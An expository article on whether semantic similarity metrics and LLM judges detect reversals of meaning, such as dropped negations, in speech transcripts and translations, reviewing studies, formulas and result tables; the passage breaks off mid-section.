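Semantic metrics compare the meaning of two texts, so they don't need a list of important words. In principle, they could catch reversals that nobody thought to list, such as "hypertension" for "hypotension". In practice, losing a "not" changes most of these metrics' scores only slightly, often less than harmless rewording does. A semantic metric can match readers' judgments of ordinary errors far more often than word error rate (WER) does and still give a reversed sentence a good score.

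### How three semantic metrics work

SemDist, BERTScore and BLEURT all rely on embeddings, which SemDist and BERTScore compare by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size, so only their direction matters.

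*Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) proposed SemDist, which compares whole sentences, for speech recognition at Facebook. A language model called RoBERTa turns each word of the reference into a list of 768 numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The program averages these lists into one list for the sentence, does the same for the transcript, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two averages from 1. A lower score is better. If a recogniser transcribes "This is a cat" as "This is the cat", SemDist is 0.0077, and if it transcribes it as "This is a cap", SemDist is 0.0157. The word error rate is 25% for both.

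BERTScore works word by word. A similar model, BERT, gives each word an embedding that depends on its sentence. The program then finds the most similar word in the other text for every word. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, give the formulas for a reference with k words and a candidate text with l words:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_j \cos(x_i,\hat{x}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_i \cos(x_i,\hat{x}_j) \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

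R falls when a word in the reference has no close match in the candidate, and P falls when the candidate has extra words. Suppose the ten-word tablet sentence loses its "not", the other nine words match perfectly, and the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.6. Then R is 0.96, P is 1, and the score is 0.98. If the transcript instead keeps "not" but replaces three other words with synonyms at a similarity of 0.9, the score is lower, at 0.97. These similarities are invented, but BERTScore does give every word equal weight and divide by the number of words, just as WER does.

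BLEURT uses a BERT model to encode the reference and the candidate, and a final layer turns the result into a quality score, usually between 0 and 1 (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*). Its developers trained it on human ratings of machine translations, so it can learn to penalize any error that raters penalized, if the error occurs often enough in the training data. Outright contradictions were rare in the translations that Hossain and colleagues read, so ratings of ordinary translations probably contain few examples of them.

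### Why a negated sentence scores as similar

A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so most of the embeddings being averaged are the same. The embedding of "not" does little to distinguish them. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, and in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high similarity of pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to this. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" end up close together for the same reason.

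Training and testing reward attention to topic. Developers often judge sentence embeddings on how well they find relevant documents or group texts by subject. Someone who searches for "is this drug safe in pregnancy" needs to find a page that says it isn't, so a search engine should place the query and that page close together. Human ratings of similarity also emphasize topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the standard scale runs from "different topics" at 0 to "completely equivalent" at 1, and has no step for a sentence that says the opposite about the same topic.

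A toy embedding with three numbers shows the effect. The first number represents the topic, the second the word choice, and the third whether the sentence affirms or denies.

| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (10, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Negated | (10, 0, −1) | 0.98 |
| Reworded, same meaning | (10, 4, 1) | 0.93 |

The third number encodes the negation, but the topic affects the similarity much more. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and don't keep negation in a single one, but they can produce similar results. MPNet, a widely used embedding model, gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

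Whether a metric encodes the two texts separately or together may also matter. SemDist encodes them separately, as does COMET, a popular trained metric for translation. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) planted errors in translations and checked whether the words that most influenced a metric's score were the wrong ones. For negations, names and numbers, the influential words matched the errors less well in COMET than in UniTE, which encodes the texts together and can line up their words. The researchers suspect that separate encoding is the reason. But it can't fully explain why metrics miss negations, because BLEURT also encodes the texts together and still penalizes negation only lightly.

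### The case for semantic metrics: agreement with readers

The best argument for these metrics is that they usually give the better score to the transcript that people prefer. HATS is a set of 900 passages from French radio and television, each with two faulty transcripts. At least five readers saw the correct text and chose the better of the two. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) counted how often each metric agreed with the readers' choice. The work probably dates from 2023, because the paper cites HATS as an anonymous manuscript from that year.

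| Metric | Agreement when all readers agreed | Agreement when at least 70% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 62.5% | 53.6% |
| Embedding Error Rate | 71.1% | 61.6% |
| Character error rate | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| BERTScore | 83.7% | 75.7% |
| SemDist | 88.8% | 78.8% |

This is a large advantage, though part of it has nothing to do with meaning. Two short transcripts often have the same number of wrong words, and a tie counts as a failure to agree, so WER preferred the wrong transcript in fewer than 37.5% of cases. Character error rate, WER computed on letters, produces fewer ties and gives partial credit for near misses in spelling. It closes almost half the gap between WER and SemDist without using any information about meaning. SemDist still leads it by 14 points, which is substantial.

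Kim and colleagues had earlier tested whether SemDist predicts how accurately software identifies the intent of spoken commands. They made versions of the same transcripts with an identical WER of 6.16%, some with random wrong words and others with milder errors such as extra articles. The software identified the intent of 94.3% of the commands in the version with the worst SemDist and 96.2% in the version with the best. SemDist therefore captured a difference that WER missed, though the errors were artificial. One of the "milder" errors was swapping two words, which is usually harmless but can change a statement that a tenant owes a landlord money into one that the landlord owes the tenant.

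A SemDist of 0.0157 means little to most people, so Bañeras-Roux and colleagues also tried to express it as a number of corrections. Their minimum edit distance is the smallest number of errors someone would have to fix before SemDist fell below a chosen threshold. Finding that number when there are five errors can mean checking up to 32 combinations of fixes. Agreement with unanimous readers fell from 88.8% with SemDist to 67.9% when the researchers counted corrected words and 79.4% when they counted corrected letters, even at the thresholds that gave the best agreement.

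This conversion could make the scoring of reversals worse. If a lost "not" leaves SemDist below the threshold, the transcript needs no corrections and the error disappears from the score, whereas WER would count it once. The method's "critical" errors are only those whose correction improves SemDist most, and these were mainly errors in nouns, names and verbs.

### The case against: planted reversals

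Researchers have tested semantic metrics more directly by taking a good text, reversing its meaning, and measuring how far the score falls. The tests from 2021 to 2024 mostly used metrics built on older models, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to current metrics.

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, made two versions of 100 restaurant reviews by changing one word in each. For example, "the staff was so horrible to us" became "so horrible to him" in the version that kept the sentiment and "so nice to us" in the version that reversed it. The average scores for the two versions differed by at most three points out of 100 on all three metrics. With real tweets, some translations that reversed the sentiment scored higher than others that kept it. A translation in which "happiness" had become "anger" had a BERTScore of 0.89, while another that correctly expressed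 affection but began "My love is like clouds" instead of "Sweetie like clouds" had 0.52. BERTScore did better on average with the English tweets, where its scores fell steadily as sentiment errors increased.

METEOR counts overlapping words and accepts synonyms, but it gives less weight to grammatical words, including "the" and "not". When a translation of "may God not forgive you" left out the "not", METEOR still scored the sentence 0.91.

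In a broader test, *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) took 1,000 machine translations into English from ten languages and damaged them in 35 ways, one at a time, to see how the scores from 14 metrics changed. For negation, the researchers edited sentences such as "a presidential committee recommended the resignation", changing "recommended" to "didn't recommend". They classed negation errors as critical, and repeated words or missing punctuation as minor.

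The sensitivity figure is the scaled difference between the metric's scores for the intact and damaged translations. Zero means the score didn't change, and a higher figure means a bigger drop. The figure is hard to interpret alone, so the last column compares each drop with the drop for an unrelated sentence.

| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 sensitivity | Share of the drop for an unrelated sentence |
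|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 100% |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 57% |
| Last word repeated four times | 0.17 | 21% |
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 19% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 11% |
| All capitals removed | 0.08 | 10% |
| Number changed | 0.05 | 6% |

Negation lowered scores from BLEURT-20, a 2021 version of BLEURT, but repeating the last word lowered them slightly more. Replacing a word with its opposite lowered them about as much as removing capital letters. Of the metrics tested, BERTScore was the most sensitive to negation, at 0.21, and to opposites, at 0.15.

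Saadany and colleagues studied about 800 translations of Arabic mental-health tweets, each with a critical error, and found an average BERTScore of 0.91. They conclude that such scores give false confidence, which is fair if a reader takes 0.91 as nearly perfect. But BERTScores rarely fall in the lower part of their range, and the version rescaled to correct for this averaged 0.51. They don't report a score for correct translations of similar tweets, so the result doesn't show how well the metric separates good translations from bad ones.

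### Newer embeddings notice negation, but not strongly enough

Tests from 2025 and 2026 measured the problem more precisely. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, added or removed a negation in the first sentence, and compared both versions using eight recent embedding models. The models scored the negated copy as closer in 23% of cases when the pair were close paraphrases, and in 52% when the two sentences were roughly equivalent (a human rating of 0.6 to 0.8).

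Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) got results that look much better in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*. In August 2026 they tested five multilingual embedding models on English sentences, each with two Greek translations, one correct and the other identical except for a planted error. They also tested COMETKiwi, a metric trained to judge translations without a reference translation. The table gives the share of cases in which the correct translation scored higher, for the kinds of error that most often reverse meaning.

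| Planted error | Five embedding models | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 90.0–95.3% | 99.3% |
| Opposite | 80.0–92.0% | 96.0% |
| Swapped roles | 69.3–88.0% | 99.3% |
| Number | 96.7–99.3% | 89.3% |
| Date or time | 93.3–100% | 72.0% |

In this test, a negation error lowered embedding similarity more than the average planted error did for four of the five models, but the drop was small, between 0.015 and 0.067 depending on the model. COMETKiwi almost always detected negation errors but was much worse with dates, so a metric should be checked on each kind of reversal separately. COMETKiwi also can't score speech transcripts, because it needs a source text in another language.

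The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Kalogeros and colleagues compared a correct sentence with a copy that differed in one respect, so even a tiny drop in similarity was enough to rank the two correctly. Cao's test compared the effect of a negation with that of a change in wording, and the change in wording often lowered similarity more. This is closer to comparing two translation systems, whose outputs rarely differ only by a "not". Speech recognition falls somewhere in between. Recognisers are mostly meant to produce the same words, so the competing errors are other misheard words, and a misheard noun can easily lower similarity more than a lost "not".

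Kim and colleagues give an example of this in their own paper. With the reference "we hitting that new club tonight girl", SemDist was 0.0167 for "we had new clubs tonight girl" and 0.0219 for "we had not new clubs tonight girl". They take the higher figure as a sign that SemDist reflects the contradiction. The score did move in the right direction, but the stray "not" added only 0.0052, while transcribing "the cat" as "a cap" added 0.0080. This comparison is rough because the sentences differ in length.

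These failures are consistent with the HATS result, because agreement with readers is also an average over errors. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues don't report how many pairs contained a reversal. If one in a hundred did, that would be nine of the 900 pairs, and a metric that chose wrongly on all nine would lose one percentage point. SemDist could be useless for reversals and still agree with readers about 88% of the time. Researchers who choose a metric by its average agreement with people therefore make the same mistake as those who choose a recogniser by its average error rate, since both averages can hide rare reversals.

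### Adding medical terms or sentiment

Shor and colleagues tried to make BERTScore more useful in medicine. Their Clinical BERTScore mixes two scores, one for all words and one for only about 20,000 medical terms and numbers:

$$\text{Clinical BERTScore} = k \times \text{BERTScore}_{\text{medical}} + (1-k) \times \text{BERTScore}_{\text{all}}$$

Eighteen people with clinical backgrounds compared pairs of faulty transcripts for 149 sentences about colonoscopies. Setting k to 0.4 matched their answers best, so the new metric uses that value. On sentences where most clinicians agreed, it matched them 75.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for plain BERTScore.

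The change probably makes the metric worse for negation, though. Like Behling's word list, the medical part appears to leave out negation cues, so a lost "no" affects only the other part, which now has 60% of the weight. The test was unlikely to reveal this because one transcript in each pair contained an error that the researchers had planted in a rare word of at least five letters, which excludes "no" and "not". The other transcript came from a real recogniser and could have lost a negation only by chance. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) found that existing metrics correlate poorly with clinicians' judgements of risk.

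Whetten and Kennington (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity*, proposed two severity measures, one based on embeddings and the other on sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text sounds. They tested both on simulated consultations with five recognisers and found that the measures captured features of the errors that WER missed. Adding sentiment makes sense because losing the "not" in "I'm not happy with the treatment" should change the sentiment score sharply. But many dangerous reversals leave sentiment unchanged, such as when "take it before the scan" becomes "take it after the scan".

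### Repairs and their costs

The obvious fix is to train a metric on negated sentences. Anschütz and colleagues built the CANNOT dataset for this, with about 69,000 sentence pairs. Half are negations or other contradictions, labelled 0, and half are paraphrases, labelled 1. They added 9,264 translations with human ratings so that the model would still detect other errors. They made NegBLEURT from a very small version of BLEURT, and they made NegMPNet, an embedding model for use with cosine similarity, from MPNet.

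The next table gives their results on DEMETR, again as a share of each metric's drop for an unrelated sentence.

| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 19% | 57% | 14% | 63% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 11% | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| Number changed | 6% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Name replaced | 25% | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| All words shuffled | 57% | 3% | 20% | 20% |

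Both repaired metrics are much more sensitive to negation, and the gain carries over partly to opposites but not to numbers. NegBLEURT's score also hardly changes when all the words are in the wrong order, so it would probably fail to detect swapped roles. That weakness seems to come from the small model it started with, which makes the comparison with BLEURT-20 uneven. NegMPNet became less sensitive to wrong names, and Anschütz and colleagues say it needs more work before anyone uses it as a metric.

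NegMPNet also became worse at search, with its average score on 20 retrieval tests falling from 43.1 to 36.1. Two of the steepest falls were on ArguAna (46.5 to 19.5), where the task is to find counter-arguments, and SciFact (65.6 to 30.8), where it is to find papers that support or contradict a claim. A model that pushes contradictions apart should find it harder to retrieve them. This explains only part of the loss, because the score for financial questions also fell by almost half.

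Truong and colleagues tried more varied training. They used GPT-3.5 to negate about 31,000 sentences in four ways, for example with "no" or an opposite, and to write cautious versions with words like "probably". They then trained MPNet to keep each sentence close to its cautious versions and far from its negations. The resulting model, HedgeMPNet, gives the hoax sentence about global warming a similarity of 0.39 to the original and gives the "no doubt" sentence 0.85.

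Each test in the NevIR benchmark has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, each of which answers one of the queries. A model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and fails, which is why plain MPNet did worse than guessing on NevIR.

| Model | Pairs correct on NevIR | Average retrieval score |
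|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.1% | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet | 18.1% | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.6% | 35.8 |

The new training improved the handling of negation far more but still worsened retrieval. Truong and colleagues describe general performance as similar because the average over 56 tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but that average hides a seven-point fall in retrieval. Their experiments suggest that the negated sentences caused this fall, since training on the cautious sentences alone left retrieval intact, though it barely improved NevIR scores.

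Cao's method avoids that drawback because it leaves the embedding model unchanged. It estimates how much each number in the embedding helps distinguish paraphrases from negations, and gives the helpful numbers more weight. In the toy example, multiplying the third number by five lowers the similarity of the negated sentence from 0.98 to 0.60, while the reworded sentence stays at 0.94. A search engine can keep using the original numbers. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point.

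The gain is also smaller. The paraphrase scored higher than the negated copy in 82% of cases, up from 77%, which still leaves nearly one in five wrong. On a harder test that combined negations with opposites, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% after training on 1,000 examples. This improvement takes an evaluator little effort, but it doesn't make the score safe to rely on.

For someone who uses an embedding only to score transcripts, a fall in retrieval matters little, and it matters more whether the repaired metric still detects wrong names and numbers. Repairing the sentence score also doesn't fix the average over a test set. If two of 1,000 sentences were reversed, scoring them 0 instead of 0.85 would lower the mean by only 0.0017. Such a metric is more useful for listing the lowest-scoring sentences for a person to read.

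### A closer look at tcpSemER

Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, bring semantic similarity to conversations with several speakers. Their metric, tcpSemER, first matches each stretch of the reference with the corresponding stretch of the transcript, taking account of speaker and time. For a matched pair, it then multiplies the dissimilarity of the two texts by the number of words in the reference:

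$$\text{semantic error} = (1 - \text{similarity}) \times \text{number of reference words}$$

The program adds these up and divides by the total number of reference words. It handles harmless differences well. Three extra instances of "yeah" after a six-word sentence count as a 50% error in WER and a 5% error in tcpSemER. Switching between two sets of text-cleaning rules changed the error rate by 17 to 56% with the WER version and by 3 to 21% with tcpSemER.

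Tawara and colleagues also say that tcpSemER penalises lost negations more than WER does. In their example, "it is lovely" is transcribed as "it is not", which gives a WER of 33% and a tcpSemER of 67%. This error adds a negation rather than losing one, and it also removes "lovely", the only word that conveyed the speaker's opinion. Another of their examples, with "a lot" instead of "a mat", has no negation and gets an even higher tcpSemER of 83%. The missing content word may therefore explain the whole penalty. Comparing "it is lovely" with "it is not lovely" would be a fairer test.

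The formula shows what such a test would have to find. WER counts one missing or added word as one error, so tcpSemER is stricter only if

$$\text{similarity} < 1 - \frac{1}{\text{number of reference words}}$$

For tcpSemER to penalise a negation more than plain WER does, the similarity would have to be below 0.86 for a seven-word sentence and below 0.95 for a twenty-word sentence. One of Cao's examples is the seven-word headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Nine embedding models gave its negated version similarities of 0.93 to 0.97, which tcpSemER would count as between a fifth and a half of one word error. Tawara and colleagues use a different model, MiniLM, which could give a higher or lower similarity. If the similarity is in about the same range, tcpSemER would penalise the negation less than plain WER does.

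This affects how to read Tawara and colleagues' comparison of systems. On two-person interviews, the recogniser VibeVoice had a higher WER than one from the Japanese company NTT (16.3% against 15.3%) but a lower tcpSemER (7.5% against 8.1%). They suggest that more of VibeVoice's errors were superficial, such as fillers. That is plausible, but a recogniser that lost more negations and fewer nouns could produce the same pattern.

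## Using language models to judge whether meaning changed

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade another system's output. Unlike an embedding score, it explains each grade, and an evaluator can adapt it to a hospital or a courtroom by describing in plain language what matters there. The evaluator can also give it the question that a patient was answering. But the judge makes mistakes too, and may miss reversals it is supposed to find.

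### The procedure

The evaluator gives the language model judge the reference, the system's output, the preceding lines, and a severity scale with examples of each grade. The judge lists the differences, gives a reason and then chooses a grade. Experts grade a sample of the same items without seeing the judge's answers, and the evaluator compares the two sets of grades. The evaluator should not tell the experts or the judge which system produced which text.

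Context matters most for short answers. In their 2025 paper *WER is Unaware*, Ellis and colleagues describe a doctor asking a breathless patient about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient could feel something in the lips but said "not throat", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so". Clinicians graded the error as significant because the record no longer ruled out a closing throat, which can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient denied nausea and said "been feeling fine", which became "it's sitting fine". The clinicians judged that error harmless.

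WER was 12% for the dangerous transcript and 33% for the harmless one. All 28 automatic metrics in the study gave the harmless transcript the worse score, while the judge gave both transcripts the same grades as the clinicians had. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

The procedure also depends on comparing the right pairs of texts. Recognisers split speech in different places from human transcribers, so Ellis and colleagues had a language model match each patient utterance to its transcript. On 463 utterances matched by hand, the model chose exactly the right segments for 96.4%. None of its mistakes affected the clinical meaning, but a bad match could easily make it look as if the recogniser had dropped an answer.

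### A judge for clinical conversations

Ellis and colleagues collected 298 faulty transcripts of patient utterances. Of these, 123 came from real telephone calls in which an automated agent from the company Ufonia questioned patients after cataract surgery, and 175 came from mock general-practice consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct text and scored whether relying on the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. A score of 0 meant no change, 1 meant a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 meant a change with significant clinical impact.

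The clinicians gave the same grade 79% of the time, and their kappa was 0.54. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. Most of these errors were harmless, so random grading would produce agreement on about 54% of items. The clinicians' agreement was 25 percentage points higher, out of a possible 46, which gives 25/46, or 0.54.

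Unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 lowers it as much as one between 0 and 1. Most disagreements here were between 0 and 1, so kappa probably understates how consistent the clinicians were about dangerous errors. The clinicians then met and agreed on one grade for each disputed case.

Ellis and colleagues compared existing metrics with these final grades on 278 of the utterances. The table shows the strength of each association as the absolute value of Kendall's τ. Because many utterances share a grade, even a metric that separated the grades perfectly would reach only about 0.7.

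| Family of metrics | Range of τ | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.21–0.23 | WER 0.21, Semantic-WER 0.23 |
| Word or letter overlap | 0.13–0.29 | BLEU 0.13 |
| Learned semantic metrics | 0.22–0.42 | BERTScore 0.23, BLEURT 0.37, entailment model 0.42 |

The best result came from an entailment model, a small neural network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran it in both directions, since two sentences with the same meaning should each follow from the other. This test is better suited to detecting reversals than a similarity score is, because "I have pain" is very similar to "I have no pain" but doesn't follow from it. Still, a result of 0.42 is too weak for a safety check, and one of these models rated "not so" as almost certainly equivalent to "not throat".

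### Tuning and testing the judge

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. A program called GEPA wrote the judge's instructions. GEPA tries a prompt on a few labelled examples, has a language model comment on the mistakes and suggest new wording, and keeps the versions that do best on other examples. The team used 218 utterances to develop the prompts, 30 to choose among them, and the remaining 50 for the final test.

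GEPA needed a number to improve, so the team gave each combination of correct and predicted grade a reward or a penalty:

| Clinicians' grade | Judge chooses 0 | Judge chooses 1 | Judge chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

This matrix penalises a miss only about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm, although Ellis and colleagues describe it as penalising missed critical errors heavily. Labelling a significant error (2) as harmless (0) loses 2.7 points compared with the right answer (from 1.5 to −1.2), and the opposite mistake loses 2.2. If the choice were only between 0 and 2, the best policy under this matrix would be to choose 2 once its probability passed 45%. An evaluator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would want a threshold of about 9%.

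The finished prompt is also worth checking carefully before reuse. It lists negation errors as significant, which is sensible for symptoms and allergies. But it gives "once a day" becoming "twice a day" as an example of a minor error, and that change doubles the dose if the patient is talking about a drug.

The judge matched the clinicians' final grade on 90% of the 50 test cases. The table compares the judge with each clinician's first grades. The last two columns are derived from the scores the paper reports for each grade.

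| Grader | Correct | Kappa | Significant errors found | Other errors graded as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 94% | 0.89 | 11 of 13 | 0 of 37 |
| Judge | 90% | 0.82 | 11 of 13 | 2 of 37 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 0.57 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 37 |

This is a good result, especially because the clinicians had the advantage of having written the final grades themselves. A grader who called everything harmless would have scored 62%, so the judge was doing more than choosing the most common grade. It also found as many significant errors as the better clinician.

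But there were only 13 significant errors. Two were missed, a rate of 15% with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 45%. The paper doesn't separate reversals from other significant errors, so the miss rate for reversals is even less certain.

The sample also differs from ordinary use. The researchers left out every utterance that the recogniser got right, and added extra utterances with a WER of at least 40% from the mock consultations. The average WER was 51%. The judge may do better or worse with a lost "not" in an otherwise perfect sentence. Both clinicians were eye specialists, although more than half of the utterances came from general practice. Gemini had also drafted the reference transcripts of the telephone calls. People then corrected them, but any mistake they missed would remain in the text that Gemini used when judging.

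Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which sells the telephone agent and would benefit from a cheap, accepted way to show that such a product is safe. This is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, which the team has made easier by publishing its code and the graded mock consultations.

The 90% figure applies to one model with one prompt. When the researchers gave the same prompt to ten other models, kappa ranged from 0.65 for Grok 4 Fast to 0.14 for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 0.46. Gemini averaged 0.79 over five runs. An evaluator who switches models therefore can't assume the old accuracy still holds. Gemini's higher score doesn't show that it was the best judge, because GEPA had tuned the prompt on Gemini's mistakes.

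### LASER and the return of the average

A judge that recognises every reversal can still feed a score that hides them. Parulekar and Jyothi (2025), in *LASER*, designed a score for Indian languages, where WER is often unfair because a word can have several accepted spellings. Their judge lists the differences between reference and transcript and sorts them by seriousness. Alternative spellings and split compounds cost nothing, small grammatical slips cost half a point, and wrong words or changes of meaning cost one point. Then

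$$\text{LASER} = 1 - \frac{\text{major errors} + 0.5 \times \text{minor errors}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

One reversal in a 20-word sentence gives a score of 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, and so do two wrong gender endings. The reversal carries the same penalty as in WER, and dividing by sentence length makes it look just as small.

LASER helps indirectly by not penalizing harmless errors. If a judge found nine in ten of the ordinary errors from each of the invented systems A and B harmless, the break-even weight of a reversal would fall from 26 to 2.6. But LASER weights a reversal the same as any other major error and only twice as much as a minor one, so A would still score better.

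On 172 Hindi sentences, LASER scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.94 with scores based on people's lists of errors. The people had the same instructions and examples as the model, so the correlation shows that Gemini can apply this scheme but doesn't test whether the scheme gives each error the right penalty.

Parulekar and Jyothi also have the judge count the words and work out the score. It would be safer if the judge only listed and graded the errors and an ordinary program calculated the score. The evaluator could then apply other weights to the same list or report the reversals separately.

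A cheaper version uses a small Llama model trained to grade one pair of words at a time. In a test, it correctly identified 25 of 28 major errors. But without the surrounding sentence, it can't distinguish a missing "not" that denied an allergy from one in a remark about the weather.

### Yes-or-no judgements

Another approach is to judge only whether each sentence kept its meaning, and to report the share that didn't. A sentence with a reversal then fails as a whole, however long it is. If the 10,000 words that A and B transcribed came in 500 sentences of 20 words, and each reversal fell in a different sentence, A's ten reversals would make 2% of the sentences fail and B's two would make 0.4% fail. The gap due to reversals would grow from 0.08 percentage points in WER to 1.6. Other serious errors also make sentences fail, so the total still doesn't show how many reversals there were.

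Google researchers developed LATTEScore, an early version of this approach, for people whose speech is hard to understand because of conditions such as ALS. Tomanek, Cave and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models as a Proxy For Human Evaluation* (2024) that a faulty transcript can still help these speakers if it keeps their meaning. The team collected 4,731 pairs of correct and faulty text that people had labelled, and used 80% of them to adapt a language model to give a "yes" or "no" judgement on meaning. LATTEScore compares the scores the model gives to the two answers.

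A follow-up, *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, 2024), reports an AUC of 0.90 for the original model and 0.88 for one with less than 3% of its size. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning gets a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.90 means the model puts about one in ten such comparisons in the wrong order. AUC doesn't give a miss rate, which depends on the cutoff the evaluator chooses between "yes" and "no".

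Amazon has worked on the same question for Alexa. In *Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants* (2024), Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues built a detector for errors that change a request enough to make the assistant fail. That criterion is narrower than a change of meaning, because the detector could reasonably not flag an error that reverses a remark without affecting the assistant's action.

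*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the Sentence-level Semantic Error Rate (S²ER) using three rounds of questions to make the judgment more reliable. In each round, a language model is asked twice whether two texts mean the same, with their order swapped the second time. A round counts as "same" only if both answers are "same", and the majority of the three rounds decides.

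If the six answers were independent, a judge that missed 20% of reversals in a single answer would miss 4% in a round and about 0.5% after three rounds. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra rounds correct only the occasional ones. Going from one round to three raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall.

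The human ratings came from 25 ordinary annotators and five experts, who judged 120 utterances in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The judge's ratings correlated with the average rating at between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on the data set, slightly more strongly than the experts' ratings did.

Jiang and colleagues then used S²ER to test a recogniser that lets users correct its mistakes. On English recordings, up to ten rounds of simulated corrections cut the share of sentences with a changed meaning from 21.5% to 3.5%, while WER fell only from 11.9% to 10.4%. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the final 3.5% is likely too low because the judge also determined when correction stopped. A sentence it wrongly accepted was counted as right and not corrected further, while one it wrongly rejected got another chance. The same model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences, made the corrections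 and simulated the user, so one misreading could affect all three steps.

Judges can also award partial credit. For *WAXAL*, a collection of speech in African languages, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade nearly 20,000 transcripts in 19 languages. The average score was 0.67 when the model could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.74 when it graded the same transcripts on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 with somewhat different instructions. Changing the scale and instructions can therefore shift the average as much as a real difference between two recognisers.

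Native speakers checked 99 of the continuous scores in Akan and Amharic, but none in the other 17 languages. Their scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the judge's, which were on average 0.03 too high. Diack and colleagues call the judge a reliable proxy, which is fair for comparing averages in those two languages but less convincing for individual transcripts, where the two scores typically differed by 0.14. A small average bias can also hide serious mistakes, because a reversal scored too high and a harmless variant scored too low can cancel out in the average.

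### How often do judges miss reversals?

Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, found that the best language models chose the same transcript as French readers in 92–94% of cases, more often than any metric in the previous section. But like SemDist's agreement rate, that average could hide reversals of meaning that the models missed.

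Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Lost in the Source Language* (January 2024). They asked language models to mark the errors in 50 English-to-German translations, each containing a critical error such as a wrong negation, name or number. The models were not shown a reference translation.

| Model | Critical errors fully marked | Share of marked words that belonged to the critical error |
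|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 19% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 15% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 51% | 14% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 29% | 11% |

The best model at finding critical errors failed to fully mark a quarter of them, even though it marked many other words. These figures make the model look somewhat worse than it was, because a partly marked error counted as a failure and some of the other marked words may also have been wrong. The models are also several generations old, so the table only shows how older models performed. It is still a good example of how to report results, because an average quality score would have hidden both the incompletely marked errors and the many other words marked.

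In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave open models a sentence and two versions of it, and asked which version was unfaithful. People had written most of the unfaithful versions by making one change, such as a negation, a word swapped for its opposite, or a different number or date. The results are F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5.

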